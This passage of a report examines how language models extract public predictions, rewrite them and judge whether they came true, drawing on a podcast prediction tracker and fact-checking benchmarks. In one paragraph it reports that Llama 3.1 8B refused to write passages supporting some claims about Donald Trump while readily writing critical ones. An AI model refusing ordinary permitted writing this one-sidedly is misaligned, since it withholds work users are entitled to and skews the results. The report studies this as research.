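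The definition is broader than is useful for scoring. It counts declarations of principle, such as a commitment to diversity and inclusion, as promises, though nobody can say on what date a company has kept or broken such a commitment. The labels are already used in other projects, including *ESGPT* (2026), a language model for sustainability reporting.

Political pledges need different verdicts from predictions. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* describes a Greek project that classifies ministers' promises as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. "Deferred" covers a common case in which parliament passes the law but leaves the details to later orders that the government may never issue. That category is useful for judging a minister, but an outsider's prediction that the policy would take effect by June would be wrong in that case. The closest earlier system, Chakrabarti's DPTAS,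 also uses language models to extract politicians' promises and judge whether they kept them.

So a tracker has to distinguish promises from predictions, and it can get this wrong. In late 2025 a programmer published an unofficial site that grades predictions from All-In, a podcast in which four technology investors talk about business and politics. Software transcribes each episode and identifies the speakers by voice. A language model picks out the predictions and stores each one as an exact quotation with a tidied-up version. A model with web search then marks each prediction right, wrong, ambiguous or, if it is too early to tell, inconclusive. The programmer checked the verdicts by having a second model grade the same predictions, but the site has no human-made list of predictions to show which ones the extraction step missed.

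In the closing announcements of a January 2025 episode, Jason Calacanis told listeners that the podcast's four hosts would be at Donald Trump's inauguration that weekend and would do some live episodes, probably on Sunday or Monday. The site recorded this as a prediction. The model worked out the dates, took "some live episodes" to mean at least one, found the episodes in the podcast's listings, searched transcripts for signs that the hosts were in Washington, and marked Calacanis right.

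The work was careful, but the statement didn't belong in the database. The hosts were describing their own plans for the next few days, so it was a promise, and an easy one to keep. Sorting statements into facts, predictions and promises before scoring them, as Forethought suggests, would have kept it out of Calacanis's record as a forecaster. Filtering out trivial statements would also help, because a talkative host makes announcements every week and nearly all of them come true.

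### The speaker and the context

Knowing who is speaking isn't always enough to tell whose prediction it is. In an episode from July 2024, Chamath Palihapitiya said that France was heading for a logjam, and added that, as Marine Le Pen had said, reform would have to wait and the country would lose another year. The site credits the whole forecast to Palihapitiya, which seems fair because he plainly agreed with it. If he had repeated Le Pen's view in order to dispute it, the prediction would have been hers alone.

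Claimify discarded a sentence that began "According to CNN" and said solar power could dominate the American grid as early as ten years from now. The model could not determine whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's, or when the ten years began. Discarding the sentence is sensible for a fact-checker, but a prediction tracker would lose a forecast with a stated deadline. It could have kept the forecast by storing the publication date and looking up the CNN report.

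Sentences also lose meaning when a model takes them out of a conversation. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulation. The sentence "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete without mentioning electric vehicles, but a checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false.

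One test measured how often extracted claims leave out context needed to check them. For each claim, a model wrote a second version with as much context as possible, and the system searched for evidence on both. With Google as the search engine, the two versions got different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions were judged supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a sentence might call a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim says only that Miller "has been described as an architect", the search could turn up a Miller who designs buildings. Claimify did better than its rivals on this test, but about a fifth of its claims had one of these problems.

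Recognizing irony takes even more context. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, give the example of a tweet stating that "Trump only became racist when he won the election". It reads as an accusation on its own, but other tweets from the same group of Trump supporters make it clear that it's sarcasm about his critics. They therefore gave their model, Claude Sonnet 5, batches of 30 tweets on similar subjects from one community at a time. Podcast hosts often joke, so an extractor that reads a transcript one sentence at a time will record some jokes as forecasts.

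### Hedges and conditions

The All-In site's page for that July 2024 episode, *Biden chaos, Soft landing secured?* (2025), lists 13 predictions. The model marked four right, four wrong, three ambiguous and two inconclusive. Each entry shows the quotation next to the rewritten version, so readers can easily see what the rewriting changed.

Some hedges disappeared in the rewriting. David Friedberg, another host, said there was "great reason to be optimistic" about an "extraordinary" return on investment in AI infrastructure within 24 to 36 months. In the rewritten version, the return "will be demonstrably positive". This makes Friedberg sound more certain than he was, and also makes the prediction easier to fulfil, because a return can be positive without being extraordinary.

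Losing a prediction's condition does more damage. The fourth host, David Sacks, said that "assuming Apple gets that right, everyone's going to upgrade their iPhones", where "that" meant building its own language model into Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the iPhone 16. The model changed "assuming" to "when", which made the condition part of the forecast. Apple then delayed the new Siri to 2026, sales didn't surge, and the model marked Sacks wrong, even though its explanation included the fact that his condition had not occurred. The prediction should have been annulled, because nobody found out what iPhone owners would have done if Apple had delivered.

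The model sometimes supplied terms that the speaker had left out. Calacanis said humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus were "only going to cost 20 grand", but gave no date. The model rewrote this as a prediction that they would be on sale for roughly $20,000, to within an order of magnitude, in the "foreseeable near term". Taken literally, that allows any price from $2,000 to $200,000. The model marked the prediction right, partly because one company had begun taking orders for a $20,000 robot that it planned to deliver in 2026. A stricter version might have required that the robots had been delivered.

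In Claimify, the model puts brackets around anything it adds that the context implies but the sentence doesn't state. The same brackets in the robot entry would show readers that the tolerance and the deadline came from the model.

### One prediction or several

Calacanis also made a cluster of forecasts about Joe Biden, who was then still running for re-election. The site divided them into three entries (the third is apparently his as well):

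| What the entry predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A whistleblower will reveal a cover-up of Biden's decline within ten days | Wrong |
| Trump will beat Biden if Biden remains the nominee, and the Democrats will hold a "speed run" to replace or re-endorse him | Ambiguous |
| The Democrats will start a "speed run" by 19 August, and a whistleblower will come forward in July | Wrong |

No whistleblower came forward. Biden withdrew on 21 July, and the party nominated Kamala Harris in an online vote of delegates that ended on 5 August. The model judged in its explanations that this fitted the "speed run" forecast, but Calacanis got no credit for it, because one entry tied it to a contest between Trump and Biden that never took place and another tied it to the whistleblower. Two of his entries were marked wrong because no whistleblower appeared. With one entry per event, he would have one right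 (the speed run), one wrong (the whistleblower) and one annulled (Trump against Biden), instead of the site's two wrong and one ambiguous.

The verdict that the speed-run prediction was right also depends on the model's rewording. The model had broadened the prediction to a fast "primary or selection process" to "choose or ratify" a nominee, which fits the delegates' online vote. In the same episode, Palihapitiya predicted that the party would skip a speed-run primary and simply choose Harris, and the model marked him right because no such primary had taken place. The same vote therefore counted as a speed run for one host but not for the other. Each verdict is defensible under its own wording, but comparing the two hosts on these verdicts would be misleading.

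There is no natural unit for counting claims, including predictions. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and that further splitting would eventually produce "California exists". For predictions, a workable rule is to split a statement wherever the speaker could be right about one part and wrong about another, unless the speaker was clearly betting on the combination. If a forecaster makes two independent predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right, the expected score is 50% when they are counted separately and 25% when they are counted as one.

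Repeated predictions also need merging. Chausson and Ross got 15,871 claims from their sample of tweets about the 2020 American election, many of them the same claim in different words. They grouped similar wordings with software, then reviewed the groups by hand, which left a catalogue of 594 claims. Without merging, a host who repeats a forecast every week for a year would have about 50 entries for it, all of which would be right or wrong together.

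### Rewriting the prediction

Fact-checking researchers call their version of specification "claim normalization". *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes a task in which participants turned messy social media posts into clear statements that someone could verify. Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues entered the English contest and, in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), were especially concerned about models adding material that was not in the original post.

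Their results also raise doubts about the scoring. They got their best score by training a small model called FLAN-T5, but other methods with lower scores sometimes produced better claims. The contest used METEOR, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. Word matching is a bad guide to whether two predictions mean the same thing. "Annual inflation will not fall below 3% before 2026" and "Annual inflation will not fall below 2% before 2026" share eight of their nine words, but in 2025 only the second was right.

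Metropolitansky and Larson's method would suit predictions better. Someone could resolve the original quotation in its full context, resolve the rewritten version separately, and count how often the verdicts differ, since a rewriting that changes the verdict is bad even if it is fluent.

Models can also write forecasting questions from scratch, as the forecasting company FutureSearch has them do. The question writer can then drop any event that is hard to define, whereas someone scoring a public prediction has to work with what the speaker said.

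Hindsight is another risk. The All-In model rewrote remarks from July 2024 in late 2025, when its training data may already have covered the outcome. The model used the word "ratify", which Calacanis never said, and ratifying Harris's nomination is more or less what the delegates did. This may be a coincidence, but a tracker could rule out hindsight by writing the specification with a model whose training data ends before the events. It could at least fix the wording before anyone searches for the outcome.

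### Three readings of a remark about inflation

Some remarks have no single correct specification. In the July 2024 episode, a host said it was "very unlikely that we get back to a two handle", at least "in this kind of era", and that the market would probably assume a "3% kind of inflation level" for some time. In traders' slang, a number with a two handle starts with a two, as 2.7% does.

The model rewrote this to say that inflation would not "sustainably return to 2%" for several years, "on the order of a decade". It added the decade and changed "very unlikely" to "will not". The model reasonably called the ten-year forecast inconclusive, since only sixteen months had passed.

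But a careful listener could have written it down in other ways. Suppose the scorekeeper sets the deadline at November 2025, when the site graded it:

| Reading | What had happened by November 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation will not fall below 3% | It fell to about 2.3% in spring 2025 | Wrong |
| Annual inflation will not fall back to 2% | The lowest figure was about 2.3% | Right |
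| Investors will expect inflation of about 3% | Bond prices implied between 2.2% and 2.6% | Wrong |

The first is the slang's literal meaning. The second is what many people would understand, because the Federal Reserve targets 2% and people usually mean that rate when they say inflation is back to normal. The third comes from the host's second sentence. All three use the same undisputed figures, so better evidence would not settle the verdict.

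Forethought's weighted average would combine the three readings. Suppose a grader gives the first reading a weight of 50%, the second 30% and the third 20%. Counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, the score is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3

A second grader, who thinks the host was talking loosely about the 2% target, might choose 20%, 70% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.7. The two graders agree about every fact but disagree about whether the host was mostly right or mostly wrong.

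The site's ten-year reading makes scoring harder because it can't be judged until 2034. Suppose a grader gives it 40% and the other three readings 30%, 20% and 10%, and only the 20% reading has proved correct. Leaving out the ten-year reading and rescaling the rest gives a score of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Counting it as half right gives 0.4. Waiting until 2034 will give either 0.2 or 0.6. A scorekeeper would have to choose one of these rules in advance and apply it to everyone.

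Averaging shows the reader which readings the grader considered, but the weights are a judgement that is harder to check than the inflation rate. If a model picks the weights, they may change from run to run, as the number of Asimov's predictions did. The model could also give more favourable weights to speakers it rates as credible, and this bias would be hard to spot in a column of percentages.

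A panel would be a better source of weights. The scorekeeper could play the clip to 20 listeners who don't know the outcome and ask each which reading they took from it. If six chose the second reading, its weight would be 30%, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. That is a lot of effort for one remark. Asking the host what he meant would be easier, but he now knows which answer would make his prediction correct.

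The average also doesn't distinguish a vague forecaster from an unreliable one. Someone whose ten remarks each score 0.5, because half of each remark's possible interpretations came true, gets the same average as someone who made ten precise predictions and got five right, even though the precise forecaster told listeners much more.

Many predictions don't need weights. Calacanis predicted that a whistleblower would appear within ten days, and none did, so he was wrong on any ordinary reading. A tracker could score only the predictions that get the same verdict on every plausible reading, and list the others with their readings but no score. It would also have to publish how many of each person's predictions it left unscored, because otherwise people could protect their records by being vague.

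## What do automated fact-checking benchmarks show?

Resolving a precisely worded prediction means finding out what happened and giving a verdict. Fact-checkers do similar work on claims about the past and present, and researchers have tested models on it for years. Chatbots now agree with professional fact-checkers almost as often as fact-checkers agree with each other. They do much worse on claims that are partly true or that the evidence can't settle, and some of the highest scores come from systems that found a published verdict and repeated it.

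### How an automated fact-checker works

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes the steps of automated fact-checking in CheckThat!, an annual competition. The system first picks out claims worth checking. It then looks for existing fact-checks, because people keep repeating false claims in new words, and searches for further evidence. Next, it compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The 2026 round added a last step in which the system writes the full fact-checking article.

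Much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2020 claim by the congressman Morgan Griffith that the United States had succeeded in reducing its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Annotators broke the claim into questions and found that emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions then rose an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Their verdict, which serves as the reference answer, was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

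The questions matter because searching for a claim's own words often misses evidence. In a small test on 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six. Searching with a model's questions found it for nine, and with people's questions, for 16. For Ruth Calder's tram, asking "which stops were closed on 25 December?" would lead to the five closed stops, which a search for "harbour tram running by Christmas" might miss.

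Checking social media posts also requires context. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that drafts corrections for posts on X. Its instructions tell the model to read the thread and top comments, look for signs that the account is a parody, search the web and X, and return nothing if it can't find enough evidence.

### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

In FEVER (2018), a widely used benchmark, systems labelled claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info", using only Wikipedia as evidence. People had written the claims for the benchmark. MultiFC (2019) took its claims from real fact-checking organisations, but software collected the evidence, so it was a poor test of searching. AVeriTeC (2023) combined real claims with evidence that people had found on the web. Its labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.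 All the evidence must predate the claim, which stops a system from finding the fact-check itself.

In the AVeriTeC benchmark, a verdict counts as correct only if the system also found adequate evidence for it. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry in the 2024 contest scored 63%. The best score in 2025 was 33%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the organisers had changed the rules. They limited entries to freely available models that could run on one graphics card and check each claim within a minute. They also replaced the measure of evidence quality with one that required a system's evidence to cover more than half the facts in the reference evidence.

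*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a related contest that uses claims with images. The contest allowed commercial models, and the top two entries, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 55% and 54%.

CheckThat! has a task on claims that involve numbers or dates, with the labels true, false and conflicting. It ranks entries by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

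F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An extractor with 60% precision and 75% recall would have an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 3,656 English claims. A program that answered "false" to all of them would be right 62% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 25.57 out of 100, because its F1 would be 0.767 for "false" and 0 for the other two labels. The lowest-placed English entry scored exactly 25.57, so it probably answered "false" every time.

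| Contest | Test claims | Labels | Commonest label | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | 1,215 | 4 | Refuted, 66.5% | 63% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 1,000 | 4 | Refuted, 71.9% | 33.2% |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | 352 | 4 | Refuted, 78.1% | 54.5% |
| CheckThat! 2025, English | 3,656 | 3 | False, 62.2% | 59.5 (macro-F1) |
| CheckThat! 2025, Spanish | 1,806 | 3 | False, 85.2% | 50.3 (macro-F1) |
| CheckThat! 2025, Arabic | 482 | 2 | False, 57.3% | 96.2 (macro-F1) |

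The human standard behind these scores is looser than it looks. For AVeriTeC 2025, an annotator could qualify by getting just over half of the verdicts right in training. Two annotators labelled each claim, and if they disagreed, two more labelled it. If the second pair also disagreed, the organisers dropped the claim. Dropping these claims makes the labels more reliable but probably inflates the systems' scores, as dropping the split articles would have inflated the scores of Allen's crowd.

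The evidence requirement, however, lowers scores, because a system can find good evidence that differs from the reference evidence. When people reviewed the evidence the 2025 systems found, they rated almost 80% of it as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but judged that 41% covered little or none of the reference evidence. Software did the official scoring, and in the 2026 image contest its ratings correlated only weakly with people's. For the winning team, the correlation on coverage was about 0.05. The contest scores therefore probably understate how often the systems reached the right verdict for a good reason.

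### Partly true and impossible to tell

The systems do worst on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The 2025 AVeriTeC winner scored 10% and 6% on these, compared with 40% on refuted claims and 18% on supported ones. The test had only about 42 "not enough evidence" claims and 17 "conflicting evidence" claims, so the exact scores are unreliable, but no entry scored above 10% on either label. Teams also have little reason to work on these labels, since they cover only 6% of the claims.

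CheckThat! gives better evidence because 18% of its 2025 English test claims were "conflicting". *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes a model trained to choose among several lines of reasoning that another model had written about each claim. The trained model's F1 was 89 on false claims, 72 on true ones and 13 on conflicting ones. Splitting claims into smaller parts slightly lowered the overall score, although it ought to help with half-truths.

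When models miss the middle labels, they usually choose "refuted" instead. In the human review of AVeriTeC, the systems had labelled 65% of the claims that people considered conflicting as "refuted" and only 6% as conflicting. The review covered about 200 examples, so the conflicting group was small. A resolver with the same bias would mark most near misses and half-right forecasts as wrong.

### Testing chatbots on PolitiFact's claims

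*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of commercial chatbots on political claims. It gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they didn't have enough information.

Without web search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a web page.

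GPT-4o's gain came partly from finding PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which it linked to in 46% of its responses (72% of those with any link). This is reasonable for a chatbot, because the existing fact-check is useful to someone asking about an old claim. But the gain is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a claim that nobody had checked.

The same problem affects the study's best result. DeVerna and colleagues built a searchable collection of summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each summary ending with PolitiFact's verdict. The search put the right summary among its top three results for 96% of claims, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. The model needed only to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict, so this result doesn't establish their conclusion that models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning. An independent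 judge probably wouldn't match PolitiFact that closely, since Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to only about 70% of the claims Lee and colleagues paired.

The six-point scale also lowers scores. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 correctly judged nearly 70% of claims from PolitiFact when the only choices were true and false. With six ratings, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated True to 47% on those rated Mostly True. Many of the errors on such a scale may be off by one step, as most of the disagreements between PolitiFact and the Washington Post were. All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

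### Memory, abstention, missing pages and language

A model may have seen a claim and its verdict in training. This seems to have helped little on the PolitiFact claims, since scores without search were so low. Cao and colleagues tested for the same effect by splitting their claims at January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. The winning system, which used that model, scored 53% on the 330 earlier claims and 73% on the 22 later ones. Memorization would have raised the earlier score instead, and Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find. But with only 22 later claims, a score of 73% is compatible with a true score of anywhere from about 52% to 87%.

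A model can also raise its score by declining to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a test of five models on 61,514 claims in several languages, where they could answer true, false or give no verdict. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% must therefore refer only to the claims it answered. Multiplying accuracy by the share of claims answered changes the ranking:

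| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on claims answered | Correct verdicts, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

Which column to use depends on the purpose. When judging someone's track record, a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one, so GPT-4o's tendency to decline cases may be an advantage, especially if a person reviews them.

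Some evidence exists online, but automated systems can't always extract it from web pages. The organisers of the image contest collected about 786,000 web addresses for the test claims and extracted usable text from only 64% of them. Some pages required a login, and others yielded only menus and cookie notices. The winning team reloaded the pages with an automated web browser and got 24% more text about the claims. A resolver that can't get past a local newspaper's login page could easily miss reports of the tram's closed stops.

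The effect of language on scores is harder to assess. The best CheckThat! system in 2025 scored 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.2 in Arabic. The low Spanish score is unsurprising, since the contest supplied about 1,500 Spanish training claims and almost 10,000 English ones. The Arabic score was so high mainly because the Arabic claims were all either true or false, while English claims could also be "conflicting". In 2026, Sinha and Shrestha scored 59 in English and 85 in Arabic. Averaging only their English scores for "true" and "false" gives 81, so most of the apparent gap between the two languages comes from the missing label.

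### Fact-checking by chatbot on X

People already use chatbots as fact-checkers. Under a post on X, users can tag Grok, X's built-in chatbot, or the AI search engine Perplexity and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

Professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, much like Allen's panel. The versions of Grok that software developers use agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, which used 188 posts. In that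 version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, chance alone could move either figure by several points.

So Grok-3 roughly matched the human standard, but that standard is low. If two fact-checkers differ on four posts in ten, a single verdict from either of them, or from a chatbot, is an unreliable basis for a mark on someone's record. The two chatbots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

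Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts, and called 51.4% of those true. The benchmark contests poorly represent what people ask about, because two-thirds or more of their claims are usually false. A model that leans towards "false" gains points in a contest but would reject many true posts on X. The Hamilton students' results suggest that the balance of true and false among pundits' predictions is probably closer to the balance on X than to the balance in the contests.

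No person checked those verdicts from Grok, but Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of 600. Among the claims Perplexity could settle, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. It judged 100 of the 167 claims with mixed verdicts from Grok to be accurate. Models that mostly agree on clear cases can still disagree on mixed ones, much as human fact-checkers do.

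Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Vague sourcing like this would be a serious fault in a prediction tracker, because people whose predictions were graded could not see which article had counted against them.

Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections and rate each other's, is a limited standard for comparison. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so the absence of a note can't confirm that a post is true. Wack and Warren compared 29,294 questioned posts with the notes, and 3.3% had a visible one. The notes are also becoming less of a human standard, because X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. Indicator, a news site, reports that AI writers' share of the notes rated "helpful" rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early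 January.

Breaking news is harder still to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers a period when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled images of earlier wars were spreading on X. The PolitiFact test doesn't measure how models handle breaking news, since most of its claims were old by the time the models saw them. A resolver can usually avoid judging breaking news by waiting a few weeks after a prediction's deadline.

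### Political slant

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier studies found the same pattern in the verdicts of professional fact-checkers and crowds. Republican-leaning accounts may post more false claims, or the models and human raters may share a bias. Comparing different posts by different people can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to attach different speakers' names to the same claim and check whether the verdict changes.

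DeVerna and colleagues looked at the sources instead. They scored each website that the GPT models cited from −1, if only Democrats had shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans had. The most common score was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the cited sites still leaned Democratic after they removed PolitiFact. The sites also tended to have high reliability ratings. The scale measures who shared a website, not whether its reporting is slanted, so this is weak evidence that the verdicts are biased. But a conservative who distrusts those outlets would have grounds to distrust the verdicts.

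Bias in one step of a fact-checking system doesn't always change its verdict. Some systems have a model write an imaginary article about a claim and then search for real pages that resemble it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused to write passages supporting some claims about Donald Trump but readily wrote critical passages on the same topics. Supporting and critical passages led the search to different documents, but the final verdicts hardly changed.

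People's trust in a fact-check can depend on which chatbot produced it. Requests to Grok came disproportionately from Republicans, and requests to Perplexity from Democrats. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. However, responses split along party lines when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Knowing that it came from Perplexity did not cause the same split.

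### What carries over to predictions

As in fact-checking, a resolver should break a prediction into questions, open the pages it finds and record its sources. But it has to reverse AVeriTeC's rule that evidence must predate the claim, since evidence of whether a prediction came true appears after the prediction is made. Some will also appear after the deadline, as when a statistics office publishes December's unemployment rate in January.

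GPT-4o's score of 0.90 with the PolitiFact summaries does not carry over to pundits' predictions, because most of those have no published verdict. The low scores on numerical claims are more relevant, because many predictions depend on whether some figure passed a threshold. The 2025 AVeriTeC winner scored 17% on those claims, about half its overall score.

These tests rarely involve deadlines. About 27% of the English training claims in CheckThat! are classed as "temporal", but these include the claim that the 1974 film *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song, which can be checked without deciding whether something happened before a given day.

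Events that did not happen are a larger gap. A fact-checker who finds nothing can answer "not enough evidence", but for a prediction, finding nothing is often a good reason to conclude that the event didn't occur. How good depends on how likely the event was to leave a trace. Suppose a resolver starts with even odds that the tram's last five stops opened by Christmas, and thinks there is a 95% chance that a search would have found a report if they had. If the search finds nothing, the probability that they opened is

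0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.048

so "did not happen" is a safe verdict. If the prediction was that a private company would quietly change suppliers, and only 30% of such changes become public, the same empty search leaves a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1), or 41%. The prediction should then be annulled or passed to a person who can ask the company.

In an example published by the organisers of CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, a model judged a rumour about a leaked photograph 15 times. Many of the attempts noted that the evidence didn't mention the photograph. The task has no label for insufficient evidence, and nine attempts ended in "false" and six in "conflicting", the reference answer. In most attempts, the model treated missing evidence as a refutation without assessing whether anyone would have reported the photograph.

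The verdict on a prediction can also depend on which day the resolver looks at. In AVeriTeC, each claim has a date, and the evidence goes no later than that. A model that searched in March for "is the harbour tram running?" would find all nine stops open, and might mark the strict version of Calder's prediction right. The resolver should therefore quote evidence of how things stood at the deadline, even if it was published later.

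## How accurately do language models decide whether a prediction came true?

On questions with clear written terms, the best system in the main published tests gives a wrong verdict about one time in 20. On questions that people have disputed, models match the official outcome between 70% and 90% of the time, and they can do worse than that on some subjects, such as what companies have done. These tests use forecasting questions and prediction markets, whose authors wrote down in advance what would count, so most remarks on a podcast would be harder to judge. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, at least where the mistakes came from careless searching.

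### Clear questions, checked by hand

The best result comes from the company FutureSearch. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that the company's system wrote about events in late 2025, such as whether American regulators would approve a particular eye drug by 31 December. In January 2026, three agents (models that can search the web and open pages) built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question separately. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

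An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions by hand. The system had got four wrong. One should have been resolved no instead of yes, one yes instead of no, and two should have been annulled.

From these four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Their method starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one error and one correct verdict to the sample, so the estimate is (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.049. At that rate, about 73 of the 1,499 questions would have wrong verdicts, or between 24 and 147 across the interval.

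The system matched the expert on 95 of the 97 questions that didn't need annulling. About 71% of the questions resolved no, so a program that always answered no would also have scored fairly well. Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement, and the system's kappa is about 0.95 if the 97 questions split between yes and no as the full set did. Allen's fact-checkers had a kappa of 0.38 when rating news articles.

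Much of that difference is due to the questions. FutureSearch's system drafted 14,073 of them and kept 11%. It kept a draft only if other agents rated it "great" for quality and for lack of ambiguity, and answered "very certainly yes" when asked whether an agent could resolve it automatically. Some rejected drafts were only dull or duplicates, but the last condition selects for questions that the resolver was likely to get right. Ruth Calder's "the harbour tram will be running by Christmas" would have failed on ambiguity. It might pass if someone rewrote it as "Will passengers be able to board at all nine stops by 23:59 on 25 December 2025?", but rewriting a prediction can change its meaning.

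The resolver also rarely annulled questions. It annulled only five of the 1,499, all on verdicts from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The expert thought that three of the 100 checked questions needed annulling because the data they relied on didn't exist, and the system had caught one of them. Using the same method as before, Bosse and colleagues estimate from those three that 3.9% of all the questions needed annulling, or about 58. Even the low end of their interval, 1.1%, gives 16, so the resolver probably missed at least two-thirds of the questions that needed annulling.

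This would matter more for public remarks than for forecasting questions, because more of them have no good verdict. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and the organisers of a recent tournament for forecasting bots annulled 30 out of 327, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. If one podcast remark in five has no good verdict and the resolver annuls a third of those, missed annulments alone would make 13% of its verdicts wrong.

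Other mistakes came from stopping the search too early. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list in a given period. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because the list is a database that has to be searched. Agents of this generation generally had trouble with search forms, pages that load more content on a click, and long PDFs.

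Another question was whether the Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between October and December. Gemini opened the page as it stood in January, found a "last updated" date within that period and then judged the question. Opus, depending on the prompt, either found archived copies from the period or reported that it couldn't verify the answer.

### Questions that people have disputed

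Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so somebody has to decide whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, uses a system called UMA for this. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, and the outcome stands unless someone challenges it in time. A first challenge can reset the question and invite a new proposal. A later one can send the question to a vote among holders of UMA's tokens. Challenges are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 challenges and 159,447 proposals.

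Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web access on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final outcome. They asked each model three times to determine the outcome from the market's rules, then compared its majority answer with the official one.

| Model | Matched the official outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
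|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
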